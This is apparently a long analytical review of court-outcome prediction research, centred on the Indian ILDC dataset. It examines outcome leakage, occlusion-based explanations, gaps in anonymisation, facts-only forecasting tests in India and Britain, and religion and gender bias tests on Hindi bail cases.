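XLNet reached 70.0% with only the last 512 tokens. Adding the rest of the document through the BiGRU raised this by nearly eight points, so the earlier text helps, but the last page or so is enough for most of the gain over guessing.

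Malik and colleagues explain that the end of a judgment usually contains the arguments and the grounds for the decision. They deleted the sentences that announce the result but kept the reasoning that leads up to it. This reasoning leaks the outcome, because a court that has rejected each of the appellant's arguments will almost certainly dismiss the appeal. The 78% figure therefore measures how well a model can infer the result from a nearly complete judgment, and is not evidence of how well it could predict the "ongoing court case" mentioned in the paper's introduction.

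The researchers used almost the whole document because, they argue, bare facts do not determine a result. Facts are open to interpretation, and judges also rely on the lower court's ruling, the parties' arguments, statutes and precedents. This is a good argument for giving a model more than the facts, and all of that material exists before the judgment does, but it does not justify including the court's own grounds, which appear in the same list. Separating the grounds from the other material is laborious because Indian judgments often have no headings, as Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Card for "IL-TUR"*. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) later attempted this separation on the same corpus.

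Models have improved modestly since 2021. Malik and colleagues had not tried language models trained on American and European legal text, because they expected these models to work badly on a different legal system. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) reports that two such models did better on ILDC after further training on Indian documents. Joshi and colleagues, who included ILDC in a larger benchmark, list a best macro F1 of 81.3%, from a model of this kind.

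### What the experts' 94% measures

For comparison, a law professor and four students each predicted the results of 56 cases from the test set. They worked alone and marked the sentences that explained their predictions. Each was right in 50 to 55 cases, with an average accuracy of 94%. They also agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 on a measure of agreement beyond chance that has a maximum of 1.

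Malik and colleagues take the gap between the model's 78% and the experts' 94% as a sign of how complex the task is. The model and the experts were tested on different sets of cases, 1,517 and 56 respectively, but a 16-point gap is too large to be due to chance alone. It shows that lawyers understand a written judgment better than the model does. Like the model, the experts read documents that included the court's reasoning, so their score doesn't show how well a lawyer could forecast a pending appeal.

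The experts' mistakes support this reading. They made 17 wrong predictions, and the paper's appendix discusses three cases that account for eight of them. In a 1954 case, four of the five experts predicted that the appeal would succeed because the court had agreed with some of the appellant's arguments, but the court dismissed it. In a 1961 case, one expert misread which side was arguing for a right that the court recognised, and another relied too much on a precedent that the court had not considered relevant. In the 1962 review case, two experts mistook the court's account of its earlier decision for the result of the new request.

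The researchers suggest that the errors may reflect the subjectivity of legal decisions, but most of the errors in their case studies seem to come from confusing language. Only the misused precedent looks like a disagreement about law, and even there the court had already stated its view of the precedent.

### What 78% would mean at a realistic success rate

Half of the test cases are allowed appeals, compared with 41.4% of the training cases. This difference changes how far a judge could trust a prediction, even if the model works equally well on both sets.

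Suppose that the model's recall is 78% for both outcomes, so that it identifies 78% of the appeals that the court allows and 78% of those it dismisses. The paper gives only the average of the two recalls, which is 77.8%, so the equal split is an assumption. In 1,000 new appeals with the success rate of the training set, the court would allow 414 and dismiss 586:

| | Court allows | Court dismisses | Total |
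|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts success | 323 | 129 | 452 |
| Model predicts dismissal | 91 | 457 | 548 |
| Total | 414 | 586 | 1,000 |

Predictions of success would be right in 323 of 452 cases (about 71%), and predictions of dismissal in 457 of 548 (about 83%). On the balanced test set, both figures would be 78%. Overall accuracy would still be 78%, but a rule that always predicts dismissal would now be right 59% of the time instead of 50%, so the model's advantage over it would shrink from 28 percentage points to 19.

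These precision figures, which Bex and Prakken discuss, depend on the court as well as the model. In a court that allows only 20% of appeals, as the Swiss court did in German-language cases, the same model would predict success for 332 of 1,000 appeals and be correct in 156 of those, so its predictions of success would be wrong more often than right.

Malik and colleagues hope that results from the Supreme Court will carry over to lower courts, because those courts have to follow its decisions and are supposed to adopt its reasoning. Even if the model's recall stayed the same there, which is doubtful given the different formats and languages, a lower court would have to recalculate these percentages from its own success rate. The 41.4% success rate is approximate even for the Supreme Court, since it covers more than seventy years and counts partial wins as successes.

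### Explaining a prediction by masking text

Malik and colleagues tried several existing techniques for producing the explanations that the task requires. Some did not work on such long documents, and others picked out only isolated words or short phrases. They therefore developed a version of occlusion, a method that hides part of the input and measures how much the prediction changes.

The method starts with whole chunks. The software masks one chunk at a time, runs the BiGRU again and calculates a score:

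s = p(full document) − p(document with the chunk masked)

Here p is the probability of the result the model originally predicted. The network's output, σ, is the probability that the court allowed the appeal. So p equals σ if the model predicted success, and 1 − σ if it predicted dismissal.

In an invented example, the model gives a 0.80 probability of success for a document with eight chunks. If masking the last chunk lowers this to 0.55, that chunk scores 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. If masking the third chunk raises it to 0.84, that chunk scores −0.04, because its text had lowered the probability. In a second example, the model predicts dismissal, with a 0.30 probability of success. If masking a chunk raises this to 0.45, the probability of dismissal falls from 0.70 to 0.55, and the chunk scores 0.15.

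In each chunk with a positive score, the software then masks one sentence at a time, measures how much XLNet's score for the predicted result changes, and divides the change by the sentence's length. The highest-scoring 40% or so of the sentences in each chunk become the explanation.

The chunk scores confirm that the model relies heavily on the end of the document. The researchers averaged the scores over test documents with the same number of chunks and plotted ten such groups. The last chunk scored highest in seven. They considered whether this was only because they had trained XLNet on the endings, but a version trained on chunks from the whole document gave similar results.

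The sentences the model selected overlapped only modestly with those the experts marked. One measure of this overlap, Jaccard similarity, divides what two selections share by everything that appears in either. If the model and an expert each marked 30 sentences and had 15 in common, the result would be 15 / 45 = 0.33. The actual figures for the five experts ranged from 0.317 to 0.333.

Another measure divides the shared part by the smaller of the two selections, so it can be high even when the shorter selection leaves out most of the longer one. For one expert it reached 0.83, but dividing by the larger selection gave only 0.35, so one selection must have been less than half as long as the other.

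The five experts explained cases differently. Three gave full accounts that covered procedural points such as the lower court's jurisdiction, while two marked only the minimum needed to reach the result, so no model could match all five perfectly. Still, Malik and colleagues conclude that the gap between the model's explanations and the experts' is wide, and they do not present the method as a solution.

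This weakens the case for using such a system to assist judges, because for Bex and Prakken any value it might have lies in the explanation. Occlusion shows which text influenced the model, but that text may not be a good legal reason. It can also miss important text. If a judgment makes the same decisive point twice, masking either passage may change the prediction little, so both would get low scores. The sentences it selects from ILDC are also often the court's own reasons for a decision it has already made. In a pending case, the method could select only from the submissions, the lower court's ruling and whatever else was in the file.

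### Taking out the judges' names

Malik and colleagues removed the names of judges, appellants, petitioners and others so that the models would not learn biases connected with them. Their legal advisers had told them that a judge's identity can be a strong indicator of the outcome, and expected the models to be more accurate with the names left in. The researchers wanted predictions to depend on the facts and the law, not on a particular judge's leanings. They deserve credit for being willing to accept a lower score, although they did not measure how much lower it was.

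An invented example shows why the advisers were probably right. Two judges each decide 100 similar appeals, and one allows 60 while the other allows 30. Together they allow 90 of 200, so a model without the judges' identities does best by always predicting dismissal, which is right in 110 cases, or 55%. A model given the judge's identity would predict success before the first judge and dismissal before the second, and would be right in 130 cases, or 65%.

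Without the names, the model gives similar appellants the same prediction whichever judge they face, as the researchers intended. But the labels still come from both judges, and removing the names makes the difference between them harder to see. A court that wanted to find and reduce such differences would need to know which judge decided each case. The system proposed by Bhupatiraju and colleagues would need the same information, because it would show judges predictions of their own decisions.

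French researchers took a different approach in *The Judge Variable*. French law forbids reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, compare or predict how they work. The researchers replaced each judge's name with a pseudonym, which kept that judge's decisions linked, and trained separate models for the 13 presiding judges with the most cases. ILDC's method protects judges better from profiling but makes it impossible to study them individually from the cleaned text.

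Removing judges' names may not fully hide their identities from a model. Most of the input is the judge's own writing, and judges have habits of phrasing and argument that could act as proxies for their names. Someone could test this by training a model to predict which judge wrote each cleaned judgment. If it did much better than chance, some of the influence the researchers wanted to exclude could remain.

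### What the released data still contains

Details about the parties can be proxies too, as in the paper's example of a 1961 case that confused two of the experts. It concerned the inheritance rights of "an illegitimate son of a sudra". Shudras are the lowest of the four broad classes in the traditional Hindu caste order, so the text reveals the family's caste without naming anyone. Deleting the word would not be a good solution, because the legal question was about the rights of a son in that position. A search pattern would match such a detail whether it was legally necessary or only a proxy.

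Names and other identifying details also survive in at least one released record. Joshi and colleagues print part of a 1951 ILDC case as a sample of the data. It opens with the appeal number, the earlier courts (the High Court in Bombay and the civil court in Ahmedabad) and the dates of their decisions. Malik and colleagues said they had removed case numbers and dates, among other details. One of the sentences that an expert marked as important begins with a lawyer's name, "Mr. Daphthary".

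This is a single record from the later repackaging of the corpus, so it does not show how common the problem is. The original paper also lists judges, appellants and petitioners "etc.", which may or may not include lawyers. But Exploration Lab describes the data as "normalized with respect to named entities to remove any biases", and a lawyer's name is a named entity. Such names may matter for prediction because a well-known advocate may win more often or have richer clients, and a surname can suggest a religion or a community.

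Finding every name in nearly 35,000 irregular documents is hard. Joshi and colleagues' benchmark includes a task that involves finding names and other entities in Indian Supreme Court judgments and sorting them by role, such as judge, witness or the appellant's lawyer. The best score they list for it is 48.6% on a strict version of F1. Masking names is easier than sorting them by role, so this score overstates the difficulty of masking. Still, it suggests that automatic masking needs checking by hand. Malik and colleagues don't report how they found the names or how many they missed.

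A reader could quickly check the anonymisation by looking for names left in 300 randomly chosen records. If there were none, the share of affected records in the whole corpus would very probably be below 1%. If 30 of the records contained names, the corpus would probably contain thousands more such records, and it would be inaccurate to call it anonymised.

### Random sampling and the missing test for bias

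As a further safeguard, the researchers selected cases without regard to the area of law or the background of the parties and judges. They call the sampling "completely random", but they also say that they collected every Supreme Court judgment publicly available on the site. Either way, they did not introduce bias by choosing certain kinds of case. Both methods would, however, reproduce bias in the rulings themselves.

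The paper could have measured whether the models treat groups differently, but it did not. It reports precision, recall, F1 and accuracy only for the test set as a whole, with no breakdown by religion, caste, gender or region. It does not measure demographic parity or equalised odds, and it includes no counterfactual test, although swapping names would reveal nothing wherever the masking had worked.

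Removing names also makes a breakdown by group harder. Researchers often have to infer a person's group from the name, as Ash and colleagues did when they used surnames to study caste. With ILDC, they would have to match the cleaned judgments to the originals and infer the groups from those. The appeal number left in the 1951 record would make that match easy, but it would also make the parties easy to identify.

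The size of the test set would limit what they could find. If a minority made up 10% of the 1,517 test cases, about 150 documents would come from that group, and the model's accuracy on them would have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Only a gap of roughly seven points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. A smaller gap could still affect many people if courts used the system widely, so a proper test would need more cases than the original test set contains.

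None of this shows that the ILDC models are biased against any group. The paper offers no evidence either way, and its precautions cannot replace that evidence.

### Who is supposed to use the system

The last safeguard is a promise about how the systems will be used. The introduction says that ILDC should lead to systems that "augment humans and not replace" them. The ethics statement argues that a professional will still make the actual decision, so no machine is deciding anyone's rights. It adds that a human expert's final analysis should provide further scrutiny and catch flaws and hidden bias.

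The paper is inconsistent about whom the system is meant to help. Its abstract begins with a system that "could assist a judge", and the introduction describes suggesting outcomes to judges to reduce the backlog. The ethics statement mainly describes legal professionals using predictions for their own strategic decisions, and it states that the system is "not performing any judicial role". Exploration Lab's later page again describes the task as meant to help judges.

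The ethical argument is strongest when lawyers use the prediction, because their cases normally go to a judge who has not seen it. If the judge relies on the prediction, it has influenced the person who is supposed to catch its errors. The losing party may be able to appeal a lower court's decision, but the Supreme Court's decision is final in nearly every case it hears.

Even when lawyers use the predictions, judges can scrutinize only the cases that reach a court. The ethics statement says that lawyers' strategic decisions remain subject to scrutiny by human judges, but a lawyer who sees a predicted dismissal may advise the client to settle or not to appeal, and then no judge examines the case. In the example above, the model wrongly predicted dismissal for 91 of the 414 appeals that would have succeeded. If these errors were more common for one group of clients, there would be no judgments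 showing the disparity among those who gave up.

Human review of single predictions is also a poor way to find this kind of bias, which appears only across many cases. The model's explanation would not help much, because it consists of sentences from the document and doesn't show how the model treats similar documents from other people. A reviewer might notice an absurd prediction, which the ethics statement also mentions. But the reviewer would need the kind of statistical test that the paper left out to notice that a group of appellants gets slightly worse predictions than it should.

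Malik and colleagues describe the corpus and models as initial steps that do not settle these questions, and they ask for more research on unforeseen social effects. That is fair for a paper that introduces a dataset, but it is a weaker basis for putting the models in front of judges, since the experiments did not include a judge, a pending case or a comparison of groups.

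## Predicting before the decision: facts-only tests in India and Britain

The ILDC models read finished judgments without the closing section, whereas a judge deciding a pending case has only the case file. Giving a model only the facts section does not fully remove this difference, because the wording of the facts may already support the decision, as Niklaus and colleagues noted of Swiss courts.

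Suppose an employee says her manager sent her home, and her employer says she walked out. Before the hearing, the file contains both versions. A judgment dismissing her claim may simply state that she left work without permission. That sentence gives a model the court's finding on the main dispute, even though it does not mention the result.

Outcome leakage can be more obvious than this. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a judgment stating that a claim "fails", that evidence was "not accepted" or that a party "failed to establish" an allegation. The paper calls a model's reliance on such phrases shortcut learning, which means scoring well by using cues unrelated to the model's intended task.

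### Identification, classification and forecasting

Masha Medvedeva and colleagues, whose work Watson and colleagues draw on, distinguish three tasks that papers often call prediction. Outcome identification means finding the result in a text that states it. Outcome classification, which is the ILDC task, means sorting finished judgments by result with the statement of the result removed. Forecasting means predicting a decision using only material that existed before the court made it.

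In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan cite a 2023 review by Medvedeva and Pauline McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of the papers (7%) did so, and their models were much less accurate than those in the other papers, many of which had used text that included the verdict.

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan do not expect better data preparation to solve the whole problem. The available documents may leave out part of what the judge knows, and judges interpret the same arguments differently. Each jurisdiction also has a limited number of cases to learn from, and its law and judges change. Kapoor and colleagues are more hopeful about narrow tasks in which the software has the same information as the person deciding, which is rarely true of models that predict whole judgments.

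The cleanest way to measure leakage is to give a model real documents from before the judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues did this in 2021 for the European Court of Human Rights, and performance fell compared with models that read text from the judgments. Watson and colleagues point out that performance could have fallen because the earlier documents contain no leaked outcome, because they lack legitimate information that reached the court later, or both. Researchers can rarely repeat the experiment elsewhere because most courts publish their judgments but not their case files.

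### Larger Indian datasets, but still finished judgments

Most Indian work after ILDC added more cases and newer models but used the same kind of text. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduced PredEx, a set of 15,222 judgments from the Supreme Court and the High Courts. Ten legal annotators, mainly law students, marked the passages in which the judges explained their decisions.

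The smaller models in the PredEx experiments read each document in overlapping chunks, much as the best ILDC model did. The large language models could take in less text, so the researchers fine-tuned them on the last 1,000 words of each document. They chose the ending because it had given the best results on ILDC, but using it meant that these models had the same problem with leaked reasoning.

On a balanced test set of 3,044 cases, the best PredEx model, RoBERTa, was 78.2% accurate. The large language models scored between 52% and 58% when asked only for a prediction, little better than guessing. The task was therefore not easy, even with much of the court's reasoning available.

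The PredEx paper does not mention masking names when it describes how the data were prepared. One of the annotated explanations, reprinted in a later paper, still contains a barrister's name, "Mr. Blanco White". The ethics statement covers the treatment of annotators and payment for computing services, but not whether a judge should make the final decision. Nigam and colleagues hope eventually to build tools that reduce the backlog and "deliver justice efficiently and transparently", a larger ambition than helping a judge.

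*NYAYAANUMANA and INLEGALLLAMA* (2024) introduced a much larger corpus, NyayaAnumana, and a language model, INLegalLlama. The researchers collected about 2.28 million documents from Indian Kanoon and kept 702,945, including short daily orders and documents from the Supreme Court, High Courts, tribunals and district courts. They used search patterns to remove case numbers, dates and the names of judges and parties. They said they did this to protect privacy, whereas the aim with ILDC had been to reduce bias. They describe their models as tools to "assist, not replace, human judgment" and call for human oversight.

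Smaller classifiers trained on NyayaAnumana produced the F1 of about 90% that *Falkor-IRAC* attributes to INLegalLlama. The best of them, InLegalBERT, reached a macro F1 of 89.4% on High Court judgments from 2020 to 2024. INLegalLlama was 76.1% accurate on PredEx when it had to explain its predictions, slightly below RoBERTa on the same test set. Its accuracy was 52.0% when it had to give only a prediction.

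Testing on judgments from 2020 to 2024 improves on ILDC's random split, but it is not forecasting, because the model was given completed judgments. A forecasting test needs cases from after the training period and documents written before the decision.

It is also unclear how much of the outcome remained in the text. To label each case, software searched the last 750 words of the document for terms such as "allowed" or "dismissed". In the paper's appendix, the researchers explain this search and the removal of names, but not how they removed the decision before giving the document to a model. If some decisions remained, part of the 90% would come from identification, the easiest of the three tasks.

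The results on ILDC add to this doubt. InLegalBERT was 83% to 87% accurate on NyayaAnumana's Supreme Court cases but only 72% accurate on ILDC, which comes from the same court. *NYAYAANUMANA and INLEGALLLAMA* attributes the gap to faults in ILDC, including case outcomes mistakenly left in the text and badly damaged words. "Concerned", for example, had become "companycerned". The ILDC software was meant to expand "co." to "company", but the full stop in its search pattern matched any character, so it also replaced the "con" in "concerned".

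Damaged words could lower a model's score, but results left in the text should raise it. The gap might also arise because ILDC counts mixed results as wins, while these models had trained only on cases with a single clear result. Or the NyayaAnumana documents might contain more clues to the outcome. Researchers could check this by deleting the last 750 words of every document and rerunning the test.

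The models missed most appeals that succeeded in part, even when these had their own label. In a three-label version of the Supreme Court task, about 18% of the test appeals had partly succeeded. InLegalBERT identified 19% of these and XLNet 22%. The models would therefore give a judge little help in seeing that some grounds of an appeal might succeed and others fail.

The 56 ILDC cases used to test *Vichara*, the 2026 appeals system, include the court's reasoning, which would have to be removed before the cases could be used to test forecasting. The sample is also small, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

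### Taking the reasoning out of ILDC

*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) comes closer to the judge's position because it tries to simulate prediction at the point when a case comes before the court. The researchers started with the full ILDC corpus and used a classifier to sort the sentences in each judgment by role, such as fact, argument or lower-court ruling. They could then leave out the present court's reasoning and add the other kinds of text in stages.

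They gave this text to three large language models: two sizes of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The prompt asked the model to act as the judge. If a document was too long, they split it into sections of 2,048 words and took a majority vote of the predictions, with ties going to the appellant. In some runs they also told the model to think step by step. The F1 scores were:

| Text given to the model | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
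|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 63.7% | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 65.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| The above and lower-court rulings | 64.5% | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| The above and the parties' arguments | 66.9% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| All of these, with step-by-step prompting | 70.2% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

More information generally improved predictions, though some of the gains are small enough to be chance. For GPT-3.5, statutes and precedents made almost no difference, while lower-court rulings and arguments added about two points each. A real appeal file would include those rulings and arguments, so these gains modestly support giving a model more than the facts.

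Smaller models did worse with the facts alone. The best, a version of InLegalBERT that could process the whole facts section, had an F1 of 63.6%. When the researchers shortened the facts to fit 512 tokens, the three smaller models scored between 54.7% and 62.2%.

These figures cannot be compared directly with the 78% that Malik and colleagues got with nearly complete judgments. The corpus is the same, but the later paper reports no accuracy and does not specify whether its F1 is an average over both outcomes. If its recall figures are such averages, the original XLNet system had a recall of 77.8%, and a similar XLNet system given only the facts had 60.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so well over half of the model's advantage over guessing would have disappeared.

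The experiment also only simulates a pending case. The facts are still the court's version, and any reasoning that the classifier mislabelled as fact would remain in the input. The statutes and precedents also come from the judgment, and the court's choice of them can reveal the ground of its decision. For example, a court that dismisses an appeal because it was late will cite cases about time limits. Before the hearing, the model would have to choose from everything the parties cited or search for the relevant law itself.

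The language models may also have been trained on the judgments they are asked to predict. The ILDC judgments are all online, and companies train these models on huge amounts of online text. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan illustrate the danger with an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Models newer than GPT-3.5 might make better use of the facts, but their training data may also include more published judgments. A convincing test would use cases decided after the model's training ended.

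Three legal experts also rated 25 of GPT-3.5's explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. With facts alone, the explanations scored 3.13 for clarity and 3.66 for how well they supported the outcome. With all the information and step-by-step prompting, those scores rose to 3.73 and 4.27. These scores are encouraging, but neither measures whether the explanation is legally correct. A fluent argument for the wrong result could score well on both and might also be harder for a busy judge to reject.

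*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* concludes that the models have not reached expert level, but the 94% figure it relies on came from experts who had read the court's reasoning. No one yet knows how well Indian lawyers would predict decisions from the facts alone.

### When the added law does not help

Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), in *NyayaRAG*, tried another way of supplying the law, through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before a language model answers. They collected 56,387 Supreme Court judgments and tested an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 5,000 of them. Depending on the test, the model received either a summary of the whole judgment or only the facts, with or without statutes, cited precedents and the three most similar cases in the collection.

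The summaries of whole judgments could reveal the outcome, because another language model wrote them under instructions to include the "Ruling by Present Court (Decision)". When a summary contains the ruling, a system that reads it is doing outcome identification. Even so, accuracy was only 62.3% for cases with a single clear result, and 67.1% after the researchers added statutes. Either many summaries omitted the ruling or the predicting model often failed to use it.

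Nigam and colleagues describe searching the whole collection for similar cases and mention no limit by date. For an appeal from 1975, the search could therefore return a 1990 judgment that discusses that appeal or applies a rule that did not exist in 1975. A realistic system would have to search only the judgments available on the day of the decision.

With facts alone, NyayaRAG was 51.1% accurate on cases with a clear result and 53.7% on the set that included mixed results. Adding statutes and precedents lowered accuracy slightly, to 50.6% and 52.6%. If the outcomes were about evenly split, these scores are close to what guessing would achieve. Experts rated the explanations based on facts, statutes and precedents at about 4 out of 10, lower than those based on facts alone.

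These results are much worse than GPT-3.5's on the earlier facts-only test, where its precision was about 70%. GPT-3.5 is a stronger model, but that may not fully explain the gap, because the older 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 also did fairly well on that test. The two projects extracted the facts differently, so one version may have contained more leakage, or the other may have lost more useful detail. Running the same model on both versions of the same cases would show whether the extraction made a difference.

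Some of NyayaRAG's other figures need checking. It reports an accuracy of 62.3% and an average recall of 30.9%, which is impossible if there are only two outcomes. Accuracy cannot exceed the larger of the two recalls, which could be at most 61.8%, twice the average. The researchers may have counted unusable answers as a third category. The results for cited precedents and for similar cases also largely repeat each other with the two groups of cases swapped, so they are weak evidence of which kind of precedent helps more.

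Nigam and colleagues do not mention masking names when they describe the NyayaRAG data, although their ethics statement calls for more work on fairness between litigants of different identities. The statement is clearer about the role of judges than the PredEx paper is. Nigam and colleagues built the system for research, do not intend courts to deploy it directly, and strongly discourage using it in live cases without human supervision.

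### Removing the giveaway phrases in Britain

Watson and colleagues could not get the forms that parties file before a British employment tribunal hearing, so they tried to measure and remove leakage in published decisions. One judgment often decides several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, and they predicted each claim separately, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. The rest had some other outcome, such as an order for more evidence.

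The models received a summary of the facts, averaging about 80 tokens, and a description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", rather than the judgment itself. Language models had extracted both from the finished judgment. The instructions for the summaries, which came from the earlier work on the CLC-UKET dataset, were to leave out the outcome. But when two law PhD students checked the test set, at least one of them saw leakage in 289 of its 1,128 claims, about a quarter.

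The main model was deliberately simple. It counted phrases of three words and learned a weight for each, so the researchers could see which phrases drove its predictions. They then had DeepSeek, a large language model, examine the 5,000 phrases in the model's vocabulary and flag any that might reveal the outcome. It flagged 200, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". Several experiments tested how much these phrases mattered:

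| Test | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.3% |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases removed from the test claims | 60.9% |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6% |
| Model trained only on the 200 phrases | 56.1% |
| Law PhD students given the same summaries | about 51% |

Guessing in proportion to how often each outcome occurs would score about 33%, so the 200 phrases alone allow fairly good predictions. Nearly all the models also did better on the claims the students had marked as leaky. Yet removing the phrases and retraining lowered the score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when these are available but can still learn a useful signal without them, so published judgments remain usable if researchers check them for leakage.

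The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. The retrained model's input was still summaries of finished judgments, and checking for listed phrases cannot identify a summary that gives only the winning side's version of events. In the example of the employee who went home, "left work without permission" contains no legal wording that obviously reveals the outcome. Performance may have fallen only slightly after retraining because the remaining signal is legitimate, or because subtler leakage replaced the phrases.

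The list is also unreliable. A law professor and a PhD candidate each checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. One flagged phrase that strongly predicted a win was "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages. A claimant would use those words at the start of a case. If such claims succeed more often than others, the phrase is fair evidence for a forecast, and the score for the 200 phrases alone overstates the leakage.

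The comparison with the PhD students does not show that the models understand employment law better. The students were advised to spend about a minute and a half on each claim, and they saw only the short summaries. The models had been trained on 32,030 labelled claims, from which they learned which kinds tend to win. Large language models without that training did worse. DeepSeek scored 47% with no examples and 54% with five, roughly level with the students. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's own training data might have included some of these public decisions.

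### Predicting the next hearing

Records of earlier hearings avoid much of this problem because clerks write them while the case is still open. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, used such records from the criminal courts of a medium-sized American city. Their model represents a case as a series of hearings and predicts which of 20 events, such as a bond order, a guilty plea or a jail sentence, will happen at the next one. It uses clerks' notes, the charges, the defendant's earlier cases and details such as race, gender and age.

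This is mostly real forecasting, because when the model predicts the fifth hearing, it has notes from the first four but not the fifth. The training and test data contained 2,533 cases and 19,459 hearings. The model's micro-F1, which pools all 20 events so that common ones count for more, was 57.2%, compared with 18.1% for random guesses weighted by how often each event occurred.

The main score is slightly inflated because the researchers gave the model the number of events at each hearing. Without that information, it scored 52% to 53%. The model may also have used information from after the hearing it was predicting. The court database stores one total bond figure for each case, including changes made over the life of the case, and the model receives it from early on. A prediction about the second hearing could therefore draw on a bond order made at the sixth. Rosen and Culotta describe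 no split by date, so their results do not show how well the model would predict after a change of prosecutor or bail policy.

The model predicts the course of a case much better than its result. Its F1 score was 99% for whether a first appearance took place and 80% for the appointment of a public defender, but 37% for a guilty plea, 34% for a jail sentence and 28% for whether a trial reached a verdict. It does not predict which way a verdict went, and many of the events it does predict, such as a prosecutor's refusal of charges, are not judges' decisions.

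Rosen and Culotta want researchers and court observers to use the model to study past cases. They say it should never make or influence decisions about an individual's bail, charges, plea or sentence. In one domestic abuse case, the model gave a 99.5% probability that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim. The court made no such order because, according to the clerk's note, nobody had given it any information about the victim. The wrong prediction led the researchers to this failure in the process.

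### What a judge would have at the moment of decision

A system that identifies outcomes is no use to a judge in a pending case, because the case has no outcome yet. It can still help a court label its old judgments and count how often different kinds of appeal succeed.

A classification system such as the ILDC models needs a nearly complete draft judgment, so it could only be used as a late check, to flag drafts whose order seems to contradict the reasoning. At 78% accuracy, it would disagree with the court in about 220 of every 1,000 cases. Unless judges make such mistakes very often, nearly all of these warnings would be false, and judges would soon learn to ignore them.

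A facts-only system could give its prediction earlier, once the judge had settled the facts but not yet applied the law. GPT-3.5's average recall on the facts alone was about 69%. If it identified successful and unsuccessful appeals equally well, and 41.4% of appeals succeeded as in the ILDC training set, its predictions of success would be right about 61% of the time and its predictions of dismissal about 76%. A judge who knew only that 59% of appeals fail would learn something from a prediction of dismissal, but this judge would have just worked through the evidence. In cases that depend on whom to believe, the prediction would also come after the judge had settled the hardest question.

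Only a forecasting system could help before the hearing, when a court decides which cases to hear first and how much time to give them. The American model might be good enough to help with some of that planning, though its F1 for postponements was only 44%. It offers a judge little help in deciding the merits of a case. Even in the domestic abuse case, a simple checklist that included the victim's details would have revealed the problem without any prediction.

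Courts are better placed than researchers to find out whether forecasting can do more, because they hold documents that researchers cannot get. A British employment tribunal could run a model on each new claim form and the employer's response, then compare the predictions with the outcomes. The judge would not see the predictions until the case was over, so they could not influence the decision. The tribunal could also ask employment lawyers to predict the same cases from the same forms. Together, these tests would show how much can be known before a hearing.

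## Religion and gender in Indian prediction models: the Hindi bail study and later tests

The ILDC paper removed names to limit bias but did not measure whether its models treated groups differently. Two studies tried to measure this for other Indian models in 2023. One swapped Hindu and Muslim names in bail cases, and the other compared GPT-3.5's results across religious and gender groups. A 2024 study asked language models whether criminal laws applied to people of different religions, castes, genders and regions. All three studies reported bias, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from their headline figures.

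### How the Hindi corpus hides names

The bail cases come from the Hindi Legal Documents Corpus (HLDC), a set of 912,568 documents from the district courts of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. The corpus covers cases filed between May 2019 and May 2021. The documents were downloaded as scans from the courts' public website and converted to text with character-recognition software. Nearly a third concern bail, the release of a suspect before trial.

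*HLDC* uses 176,849 bail orders for its prediction task, about 62% of which granted bail. The models received the facts and both sides' arguments, but not the judge's summary or the result. The best accuracy was 82% on a random split and 78% on districts that were not in the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks can achieve binary bail judgement classification* (2024) later reported higher accuracy on the same task. Like the ILDC paper, *HLDC* presents its models as a way to help judges, not replace them.

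To hide identities, software checked each document against lists of first names, surnames, places and titles such as "Pandit", and replaced every match with the same tag. The researchers extended the lists by running a slower name-finding model on some of the documents. They also removed words from the lists that have an ordinary meaning, such as "gaya", which is both a city and the Hindi for "went". Names with a second meaning can therefore stay in the text, as can names missing from the lists or misspelled by the scanning software.

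*HLDC* also reports removing gender information, which is difficult in Hindi because verbs usually agree with the gender of their subject. "Went" is "gaya" for a man and "gayi" for a woman, so a sentence can reveal a person's gender even after the name is removed. Location is also hard to hide. The researchers found that "gaushiya", a word for cows and related animals, appears mostly in northwestern districts such as Rampur, Moradabad and Bijnor. Muslims make up a far larger share of the population there than in the state as a whole, so the word could act as a proxy for religion as well as region.

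### Swapping Hindu and Muslim names

Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, took a random sample of 10,000 HLDC cases and reduced each one to seven features: five keywords and two crime categories. To choose the keywords, they first sorted the vocabulary into 85 topics with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One topic included the words for "dowry", "marriage", "deceased" and "in-laws' house". They took three keywords from each case's main topic and two from its second topic. A language model then used the keywords to assign the two crime categories, such as theft or murder.

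The researchers trained a decision tree on these features. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of simple questions, such as whether a certain keyword is present, so people can follow how it works. They then selected the cases that had a Hindu or Muslim name among the keywords, replaced that name with one from the other community, and measured how much the predicted probability of denying bail changed:

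| Crime category | Gap in predicted probability of denial |
|---|---|
| Theft | 0.48 |
| Dowry | 0.38 |
| Murder | 0.071 |
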